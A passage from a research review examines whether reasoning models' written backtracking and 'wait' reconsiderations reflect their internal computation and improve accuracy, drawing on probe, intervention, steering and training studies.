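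An early prediction shows which answer the model favors at that point, but the answer could still change. To test whether written reversals accompany such changes, the researchers had Gemini label each paragraph of the traces as backtracking, a reconsideration, a sudden realization or none of these. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, which made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on MMLU.

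| Turning points per 100 paragraphs | Probe confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realization | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. If all the traces were equally long, about a quarter of the turning points would be in traces where the probe's output was stable. Some of the other traces also have no large shift, such as one where confidence starts at 85% and rises steadily. A hard question could also lower the model's confidence and make it hesitate more often without the drop in confidence and the hesitation happening at the same point.

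Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20% in the probability of the leading option from one paragraph to the next, and checked whether turning points were more common within ten paragraphs of a jump. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one on MMLU, but this didn't hold on GPQA Diamond. In gpt-oss, turning points tended to come before the jumps, as if writing the reconsideration had changed the answer. Other window lengths and thresholds gave substantially different results, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent pattern.

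This may be partly because the probe averages over the whole trace so far, so a sudden change at one token could take several paragraphs to show up in its prediction.

Individual traces can still show clearly whether the probe's prediction changed with the text. One question asks what Python 3 prints for a line of code written in the style of Python 2. At first, the probe assigned about 90% confidence to the answer that would be right for Python 2. At paragraph 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed too. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start and did not change, even though the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

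Many written reconsiderations can't involve a change of answer, because about 87% of the traces that Cheng and colleagues studied contain only one distinct answer. Confidence in that answer may still rise or fall. A model can also change its answer without writing anything, as the latent reasoning model that Cui and Ye examined does.

### Whether the written passage affects the answer

Deleting or altering a step to see if the answer changes is a poor way to test whether a check matters. If a model solves a problem and then confirms the result by another method, altering the check doesn't change the answer, because the original solution is still there. But the check might have been enough to produce the answer by itself.

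Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier text intact and once with its numbers altered. Let s be the step, C the text before it, and s′ and C′ the altered versions. Each time, they stop the model right after the step, make it give an answer, and record the probability P of y, the answer it reached with the full trace:

necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

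sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The alterations are small, adding or subtracting up to 3 from the numbers. If the step has no numbers, the researchers delete it instead.

Suppose altering a check lowers P from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier work is intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when that work is altered. The necessity is 0.01 and the sufficiency is 0.60, which average to a score of 0.305. The check would have seemed useless if only necessity had been measured. Steps that score close to zero on both are decorative, meaning they have almost no effect on the answer.

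Most steps scored low. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. About 12% of the steps in which this model checked its own work scored below 0.005, compared with 21% for Nemotron-1.5B, which was also fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. A score of 0.005 is very low, so checks that score above it don't necessarily matter much. In a separate experiment on Nemotron, steps that scored below 0.03 were hardly distinguishable from steps that scored zero. With a cutoff of 0.03, more checks would count as decorative.

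One decorative check concerns an octagon cut from a square with 10-inch sides. The model finds that each side of the octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" the value more accurately, gets 4.1421356 and rounds it to 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. The low necessity is unsurprising because the model had already found the answer. The check also had little effect when the earlier numbers were wrong, which is more surprising because it contains the right answer.

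The method probably undercounts important early steps in a trace, because it measures a step's effect on an immediate answer rather than on the rest of the solution. Halfway through a hard problem, the model may be unable to give the final answer whatever the current step contains. P is then near zero in all four conditions, so the step scores low even if the rest of the solution depends on it. This could be one reason later steps scored higher on average.

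Altering a step can also change how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Kang and colleagues who counted repeated answers) studied gpt-oss-20b, an RL-trained model, as it added three-digit numbers in small steps. They altered a number in one step and checked whether the model's next result followed from the altered number. Averaged over the steps, it did 39% of the time. Even when the model just had to copy the finished sum, it copied an altered sum only about half the time.

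That evidence suggests that the model makes little use of many of the written sums, but this kind of test may greatly understate how much an ordinary, correct number matters. The model seems to attend less to a number that looks wrong. The researchers repeated the test for one of the additions while forcing the attention heads to use patterns recorded on unaltered problems. The model then followed the altered number 73% of the time, compared with 21% when its attention was free to adjust and 15% when the forced patterns came from other altered problems.

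The same thing could lower the True-Thinking Scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which also alter numbers. But the models and tasks differ, and nobody seems to have computed these scores with attention held fixed.

Zhao and colleagues tried to change whether a model uses a step. They took the difference between the mean activations of steps that scored at least 0.9 and steps that scored zero, and called it the TrueThinking direction. When the model answered correctly despite an altered step, they added the direction at that step to see whether the model would start making errors. When an altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, they subtracted the direction to see whether the right answer would return. The table shows how often the answer changed on MATH problems with this direction and with a random vector of the same length.

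| Model | Direction added: TrueThinking / random | Direction subtracted: TrueThinking / random |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% / 2% | 69% / 30% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% / 5% | 54% / 48% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 60% / 22% | 56% / 45% |

The effect is large in the Qwen model but small in the Llama model, where a random vector restored the right answer almost as often. Adding the direction also increased attention to the step, but directly scaling up attention in one layer usually had less effect. The first test counts any change to a wrong answer, not only the error that the altered step would produce, so it could include some answers that the steering disrupted.

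The researchers then applied the direction to decorative checks in cases where altered earlier work had led the model to a wrong answer, even though an intact check contained enough information to reach the right one. Steering at the check recovered the right answer in about half of these cases. At least in this artificial setting, the checks therefore contained information that the model could have used but had not.

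Reading the trace doesn't reliably show which steps depend on which. ReasoningFlow, by Lee and colleagues, compares the logical links between steps, as labelled from the text, with a measure of internal dependence. To compute the measure, they block attention to one step and record how much the model's predictions for a later step change. In QwQ-32B's traces on AIME, the measure predicted the labelled links no better than choosing the nearest steps did. This shows that neither kind of evidence can replace the other. It doesn't show that the labelled links are wrong, because distance between steps may add noise to the measure.

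### Whether the stated reason is the trigger

After one of the alterations in *Schrödinger's CoT*, gpt-oss-20b wrote "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" and reached the correct total, 268. Going by the text, the model corrected itself because the sum was wrong. But a model that can add three-digit numbers without writing out the steps may already have computed the total, and might have corrected 812 only because it couldn't lead to 268.

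Kang, Musker and colleagues let the model continue freely after such alterations and labelled 60 of the traces by hand:

- In 73%, the model openly corrected the error, as in the example above.
- In 13%, it continued with the error but gave the correct total anyway.
- In 10%, it worked the error into a new route to the correct total.
- In 3%, it followed the error to a wrong total.

When a language model labelled 3,072 traces, the share of open corrections was similar, at 67%. The researchers point out that these corrections are ambiguous, since the model that wrote the trace could be repairing the local sum or defending a total it already has.

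The researchers think the model uses the new routes to justify an answer it already knows, but this isn't certain. In one case, the model had to add 175 to 252, and the researchers changed the first part of the 175 from 100 to 500. The model wrote 252 + 500 − 325 and got 427, the right total. It could have found the 325 by subtracting 175 from 500, which doesn't require knowing the total.

Testing the model on longer sums would help distinguish between the explanations. If the numbers had too many digits for the model to add without writing out the steps, it would have no finished total to compare with. If it still corrected itself just as often, the corrections would have to come from the local error.

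Some evidence suggests that written doubts reflect the quality of a model's work. Lee and colleagues studied remarks in which three reasoning models judged their own earlier steps on AIME and GPQA Diamond. A language model rated 78% of the steps as correct when the remark was positive, 66% when it was uncertain and 46% when it was negative. But nearly half of the steps that the models criticized were still rated correct, and problem difficulty could also explain this pattern, since a hard problem could produce both more errors and more doubt.

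The planted-error tests described earlier are stronger in this respect. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, for example, the solutions differed only in the error, and the error made "wait" more likely. So an error can cause the model to write "wait", but these tests don't show whether the reason it then gives is accurate.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) attributes overthinking to an internal bias. Its materials include questions that the model must answer directly, such as how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". If the model's early guess at an answer conflicted with the one it reached by reasoning, the conflict could make it write "Wait", even if it then gave a different reason.

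*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the explanations that eight models gave for opposite decisions. The models answered factual questions while reading a document with a false answer, and the same model sometimes accepted that answer and sometimes rejected it, depending on its instructions. Across 71 pairs of opposite decisions, the two explanations had an average similarity of 0.784. The average was 0.817 when the model made the same decision both times and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions.

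In one pair, the document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned in both explanations that Seki was an astronomer, had discovered a comet and taught the guitar. It then partly accepted the document's claim in one and rejected it in the other.

These results suggest that most of an explanation can stay the same when the decision changes, but they don't show that the stated reason was false. Before comparing the explanations, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which were the most likely places to find a stated reason for the different decision. The measure also compares the overall meaning of two texts, so one decisive sentence would hardly affect it. The two decisions came from separate runs with different instructions, not from a reversal within one trace.

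### Changes of answer and changes in the working

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for reversals in more than a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, and collected traces at many points in training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way. A trace counted as containing a shift if it had a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the reasoning had really changed course.

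Only 6.3% of the traces contained a shift. In the smallest model, those traces were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. But about five in six of this model's shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved. In mathematics, traces with a shift were right 14% of the time, compared with 33% for those without, and comparing traces on the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. A shift may also be a sign that an attempt was already going badly, so even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing course did harm.

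Most of these models are small and had short reinforcement learning runs, and they may reconsider much less than models trained to write long traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they give a shift rate of 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, so it is hard to tell how far the finding extends. They acknowledge that their method misses changes the model doesn't put into words.

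In *First Try Matters*, Kang and colleagues studied eight larger or more heavily trained models. As described earlier, usually under 2% of the pairs of successive proposed answers went from wrong to right. The share of traces with a correction can be higher, because a trace can contain several pairs. A hand-checked sample of 100 traces contained 426 proposed answers, or about three pairs per trace, so a 2% rate would mean six or seven corrections per 100 traces.

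Corrections of a proposed answer are still rare. But the study counts only corrections made after the first proposed answer, and the model may have corrected several mistakes in its working by then. On harder problems the first proposal comes later, so more of the trace is left uncounted.

Lee and colleagues labelled 1,260 whole traces from five models, three of them reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b). The reasoning models checked intermediate steps about three times as often as final answers. When a check led a model to replace a step, the language-model judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements led to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the original steps.

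Checks within the working do improve the steps, but the same figures show that most of the replaced steps were already right, at least according to the judge. Four-fifths of the replacements didn't contribute to a correct final answer.

The two sets of results seem to conflict mainly because the studies count different events as revisions. In the chemistry example from the first section, a model puts the weight of an ethoxy group at 31, writes "Wait" and corrects it to 45. Some studies would count this as a revision and others would not.

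| Study | What it looks for | Does the ethoxy correction count? |
|---|---|---|
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | A cue word and a real change of course | Probably not, because the method stays the same |
| Kang and colleagues | A different answer from one proposal to the next | Only if it falls between two proposals and changes the answer |
| Boppana and colleagues | A jump in the probability of the leading option | Only if the wrong weight had affected which option led |
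| Zhao and colleagues | An effect on the answer the model gives if stopped there | Only if the model could already give its answer at that point |
| Lee and colleagues | A step that contradicts or corrects an earlier one | Yes |

A single trace can therefore contain many checks of its working, some of which fix real mistakes, and then repeat one answer several times without changing it. Counting hesitation words would not separate the checks from the repetitions. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), "wait" made up 87% of the phrases counted as signs of a reversal. The paper uses its count only to compare conditions, because nobody has yet checked the list of phrases against hand labels.

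However, the evidence that models correct intermediate steps comes almost entirely from the text. When Lee and colleagues report that a replacement contributed to the final answer, they mean that labelled links connect the two. Their own comparison shows that such links are a poor guide to whether one step depends on another inside the model. The tests by Boppana and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues track the final answer rather than intermediate steps. Kang, Musker and colleagues followed intermediate sums, but only in simple additions where they had altered a number.

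Applying the internal tests to the intermediate value could close this gap. In the ethoxy example, a probe for the group's weight could show whether the model had shifted from 31 towards 45 before it wrote "Wait", or only during the recalculation. Changing the 45 to another number, once with attention free to change and once with it held fixed, would show whether the rest of the solution depends on that value.

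## Whether reconsidering improves the answer

A revision can change the model's working without making the final answer any better. Even so, backtracking is often given as a main reason why reasoning models do well. Ward and colleagues call it "a key mechanism in reasoning models' enhanced capabilities", and on a poster about the same work Ward and colleagues attribute to it a substantial fraction of the accuracy gap between base models and reasoning models. The usual argument is short:

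1. Reasoning models backtrack more than their base models.
2. Reasoning models are more accurate than their base models.
3. So backtracking explains at least part of the gain.

The first two statements are true of most of the models described so far. But the third follows only if no other change from training could explain the gain, and training changes many things. For example, starting the answer with "To" alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by at least 10 points.

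### Where the correlation breaks down

Models can improve a great deal without picking up the habit of writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote "wait". Phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it.

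They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear once in three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the length limit and received no reward, which could have discouraged any habit that lengthened answers, but "Wait" also disappeared when the limit was much higher. These are counts of words, so the models may still have tried alternatives without announcing them.

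Within a single model, the correlation can reverse. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) compares right and wrong traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. By one of its middle definitions of backtracking, 98% to 99% of the wrong traces on AIME 2024 contained backtracking, compared with 77% to 80% of the right ones. Backtracking also tended to start later in the wrong traces, after about 3,500 words instead of 2,500.

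Hard problems lead to more errors and more backtracking, and a longer trace has more room for both. It would therefore be hasty to conclude that backtracking does harm. Cui and Ye make the opposite mistake when they write that Huginn is more accurate because it revises.

Traces with a lot of rechecking may also raise accuracy when used as training data. Kang and colleagues, who counted repeated answers, tested this with correct traces that proposed the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace at the first proposal, the second and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version of the data. Each version contained 28 million tokens.

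Training on traces with six proposed answers gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on traces with one, even though the six-answer set covered only half as many problems. But 3.75 of those points came from the trained models' first proposed answers being more accurate, and everything they wrote afterward added 0.3. The models do a lot of working before they propose a first answer, though, and they may have learned to correct more mistakes there. The experiment rules out only the idea that the gain came from correcting proposed answers.

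### Removing half the backtracking

A better test is to reduce backtracking and see whether accuracy changes. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes such an experiment on models trained by reinforcement learning. Removing an internal signal that drives backtracking roughly halved how often the models backtracked but did not change how often they were right. This held in several model families and on both mathematical and other problems.

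Only the abstract seems to be public. It doesn't name the models or tasks, and it gives no accuracy figures or error bars.

The abstract also outlines a circuit with four parts, mapped in one model:

- a sensor, whose input the abstract doesn't specify
- an evaluator, which represents whether the reasoning is on a correct path
- a gate, which combines the two
- an actuator, which produces the word that opens the backtracking

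Whether the model changes course is settled before it writes the word that signals the change. The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds the gate. The gate is spread across many directions in the activations, so researchers can reproduce it only by changing many of them at once. How the sensor and evaluator combine depends on the subject, and a preregistered framework correctly predicted the gate's sign in every subject tested.

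This is a version of the rewiring account, in which training adds a new connection between parts that mostly existed already. A diffuse gate would also explain why Ward and colleagues could not make a base model backtrack by steering it along one direction.

If an evaluation of correctness helps trigger backtracking, it is odd that halving the backtracking doesn't make the answers worse. Perhaps the models often detect errors but seldom fix them. Or the experiment may have missed a real decline in answer quality.

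### Why unchanged accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose backtracking turns a wrong answer into a correct one on 4% of problems. Removing a random half of the backtracking would then lower accuracy by two points. If a model gets about 80% of 500 problems right, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a two-point loss would usually go undetected. Detecting it reliably would take about 6,300 independent answers in each condition, although comparing the same problems with and without the backtracking signal would reduce that number.

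The half that disappears is probably not random either, because weakening a signal should first eliminate the backtracks it was barely strong enough to trigger, and those may be the least useful. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this. Checks that only confirmed what the model had already written tended to open with a low-probability word. Blocking "wait" wherever its probability was low shortened the traces and preserved accuracy.

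The model can also compensate by using other words to start the checks it needs, as it did in the same experiments. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) bans 17 words, and Kou and colleagues cite it as evidence that such bans do little harm to RL-trained models. Yet Kim and colleagues' ban on nine words made two R1-Distill models clearly less accurate. Distilled models may depend more on these words. The lists also differ, and the longer one includes ordinary words such as "now" and "any", so banning them affects more than reflection.

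The average effect of backtracking can hide a few cases where it is valuable. In *ReasonOps* (2026), a language model classified 1,294 instances of backtracking on GPQA. About 85% rechecked a single calculation or fact, 13% reopened part of the problem, and only 1.6% abandoned the strategy. If most of the benefit comes from the rare changes of strategy, removing many local rechecks would hardly affect the score. Gains and losses can also cancel out, as they did when Cheng and colleagues made Olmo 3 more confident.

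Suppressing reconsideration is most likely to lower accuracy on hard problems, where the first attempt fails more often. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, removing the hesitation features lowered accuracy only on AIME 2025. A more sensitive experiment would use problems that a model had solved only after backtracking. Researchers could restart the model many times from just before it backtracked, with and without the hesitation features, and count separately the answers that backtracking corrected and those it made wrong.

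### Adding a "Wait"

The opposite experiment makes a model reconsider when it was about to stop. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces and then appended "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or by two problems out of 30. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates this result and notes that the gains level off and that the text eventually fills the model's context window.

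Later tests were less encouraging. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple*, found that the accuracy of the *s1* model fluctuated after the fourth "Wait" because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. Before the fourth "Wait", it had changed its answers to only two problems. Wu attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in *s1* to the effect of cutting traces short, which makes the model answer too early. The table shows Wu's results for four other models on AIME 2024.

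| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answers unchanged by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 99% |

The R1-Distill model gained nothing, perhaps because it had already done its checking. The others each gained only a few answers. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports similarly mixed results with up to eight additions. One version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did better than two comparison versions until the eighth addition, when its accuracy dipped. One of the comparison versions got steadily worse.

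For the most recent test, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (*Budget Internalization*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B with answers capped at about 4,000 tokens. The model then kept its answers short even when allowed 64,000 tokens, and at that limit its AIME accuracy was 30 points lower than before the training. To see if more thinking would recover the lost accuracy, they deleted the model's final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens per problem. Accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on a set of programming problems.

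Long reasoning clearly helped the original model on AIME. Cutting that model off at 4,000 tokens and making it answer raised its score by 56 points on GPQA but only 9 on AIME, compared with leaving the unfinished traces unanswered. So by that point it often had an answer to the science questions, but rarely to the AIME problems. The capped model had probably lost the ability to use extra room for reasoning well, and adding "Wait" at the end didn't restore it.

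*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why a bare "Wait" achieves so little. Knowing where an attempt first went wrong narrows the search far more than knowing only that it failed. A problem with ten steps, three options at each step and a single correct path has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible paths, and rejecting whole paths one at a time takes about 29,500 tries on average. If each failure reveals the first wrong step, the model can keep everything before it and try another option there, so it needs at most two failures per step, or 20 in all. The theory also covers reflection that sometimes blames a correct step or notices the error late.

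### Training a model to judge answers

Better judgement might therefore help more than additional checks. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 instruction models. One copy was rewarded for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The researchers then tested both copies on problems from six benchmarks.

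| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy, tokens | Trained to judge: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 | 21.7%, 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5%, 3,273 | 29.5%, 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9%, 4,458 | 38.4%, 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens. Training to solve did not consistently improve judging. It changed the models' accuracy in judging solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by between −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training to judge raised it by 5.0 to 16.7 points. Training to judge also helped models recover more often when they continued partial solutions with planted mistakes. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave a higher average accuracy than training to solve alone at all three model sizes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

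Chen and colleagues infer that the models learned to check their work when something was wrong and to skip pointless checks. The shorter traces and the recoveries fit this inference. But a model may have to work through a problem to judge a solution, so this training could also have improved the first attempt.

The benefit may also be small. On MATH-500, with the answer chosen by majority vote, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge.

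### Which tasks gain from a second look

Whether a second look pays off depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. If a model starts with accuracy p, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − ps

If a model's initial answers are 80% accurate, reconsidering them raises accuracy only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it makes right answers wrong. At 90%, it must correct them at more than nine times that rate.

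Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They asked each of five models to review its own finished answer without outside feedback. One task was SAT, the kind of logic puzzle Phua and colleagues used, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Another was the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions.

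| Model | SAT: repaired / spoiled | BBEH choice: repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% / 2.1% | 8.5% / 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% / 0% | 12.8% / 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% / 0.4% | 7.0% / 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% / 0.4% | 15.5% / 9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% / 0% | 4.0% / 2.9% |

On SAT, every model improved after reconsidering, and almost no right answers became wrong. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers but changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Across BBEH's subtasks, the average gain tended to be larger where two language-model judges rated answers as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) or the task as needing more reasoning (0.54).

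The word game Codenames has no clear standard for a right answer. When asked to review its first clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The other four models improved, so the game alone doesn't explain the drop.

These reviews followed a finished answer and a new prompt, so they differ from backtracking inside a trace. They also used more computation than the single answers they were compared with. A second independent attempt might have helped as much on some tasks.

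Letting a model backtrack can also have mixed effects. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) has models solve spatial puzzles move by move, with or without the option to undo moves. The option raised scores by 1.1 to 2.7 points for weaker models such as R1-Distill-32B, but lowered them by 1.8 to 5.8 points for gpt-oss-120b and Olmo 3.1 32B. With the option, gpt-oss-120b finished more puzzles but solved fewer correctly.

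### One long search or several short attempts

Time spent backtracking could instead go into fresh attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two using equal amounts of compute. They trained small transformers from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. Some models learned from full records of a conventional program's search, including its dead ends. Others learned only from correct solutions and made several independent attempts at each puzzle. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

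Backtracking did worse than fresh attempts on Countdown but better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to search depth. A hard Sudoku takes about 60 correct entries in a row, so starting over discards a lot of correct work, while a Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations. Long traces are also at a disadvantage because the computation for attention grows with the square of their length.

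On Countdown, the training data also limited the backtracking model. The search program it copied solved only 57% of the puzzles, and making the model larger didn't help. Writing out every step seems to have been wasteful too, since a model trained on traces that skipped one step of the search did about as well as the model trained on solutions.

After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown puzzles, more than the program it had learned from, and its search resembled the program's less closely. The other model became much better on its first attempt, but its attempts grew so similar that making more of them helped less. A model that only imitates another system's backtracking may therefore benefit less from it than one also trained with reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to generalize from distilled models.

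The comparison favours independent attempts in one respect, because it assumes that someone can recognize a right answer without extra work. That assumption is reasonable for Countdown and Sudoku but not for most questions people ask a reasoning model.

### Why rewards can leave useless steps in place

Reinforcement learning can leave useless checks in place because a reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish between the steps that led to it. In GRPO, every token in an answer shares the same score Aᵢ, so a pointless "Wait" in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If such a "Wait" is equally common in right and wrong answers, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, so training doesn't remove it.

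Whether training makes a model write "wait" more often depends on the details of the training. When Olmo 3's developers rewarded final answers, the word's frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the frequency fell slightly.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the answer depends on the reasoning. (This is a different team from the Yu and colleagues who trained tiny transformers to reflect.) They cut a trace of T tokens off after each token k and recorded the probability pₖ that the model would give its eventual answer at that point. Their measure is the average distance from the final probability:

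causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model would give the same answer with the same probability from the start, the score is zero. If the model settles on its answer halfway through and spends the rest of the trace confirming it, the second half adds almost nothing to the sum.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second measure, which tests whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a copy trained to answer directly did about as well as the one trained to reason. Where either measure ended high, the model trained to reason scored about 18 points higher.

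The measure covers the whole trace, so it can't identify a useless check in an otherwise useful solution. The model was also small and had no earlier training on long reasoning traces. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy can rise under these rewards while the written reasoning contributes very little.

Two changes to training made answers depend more on the reasoning, as measured by causal importance. On eight tasks where the reasoning had mattered least, fine-tuning on 64 explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance at the end of training from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also improved accuracy. Adding causal importance to the reward raised it too, but left accuracy about the same.
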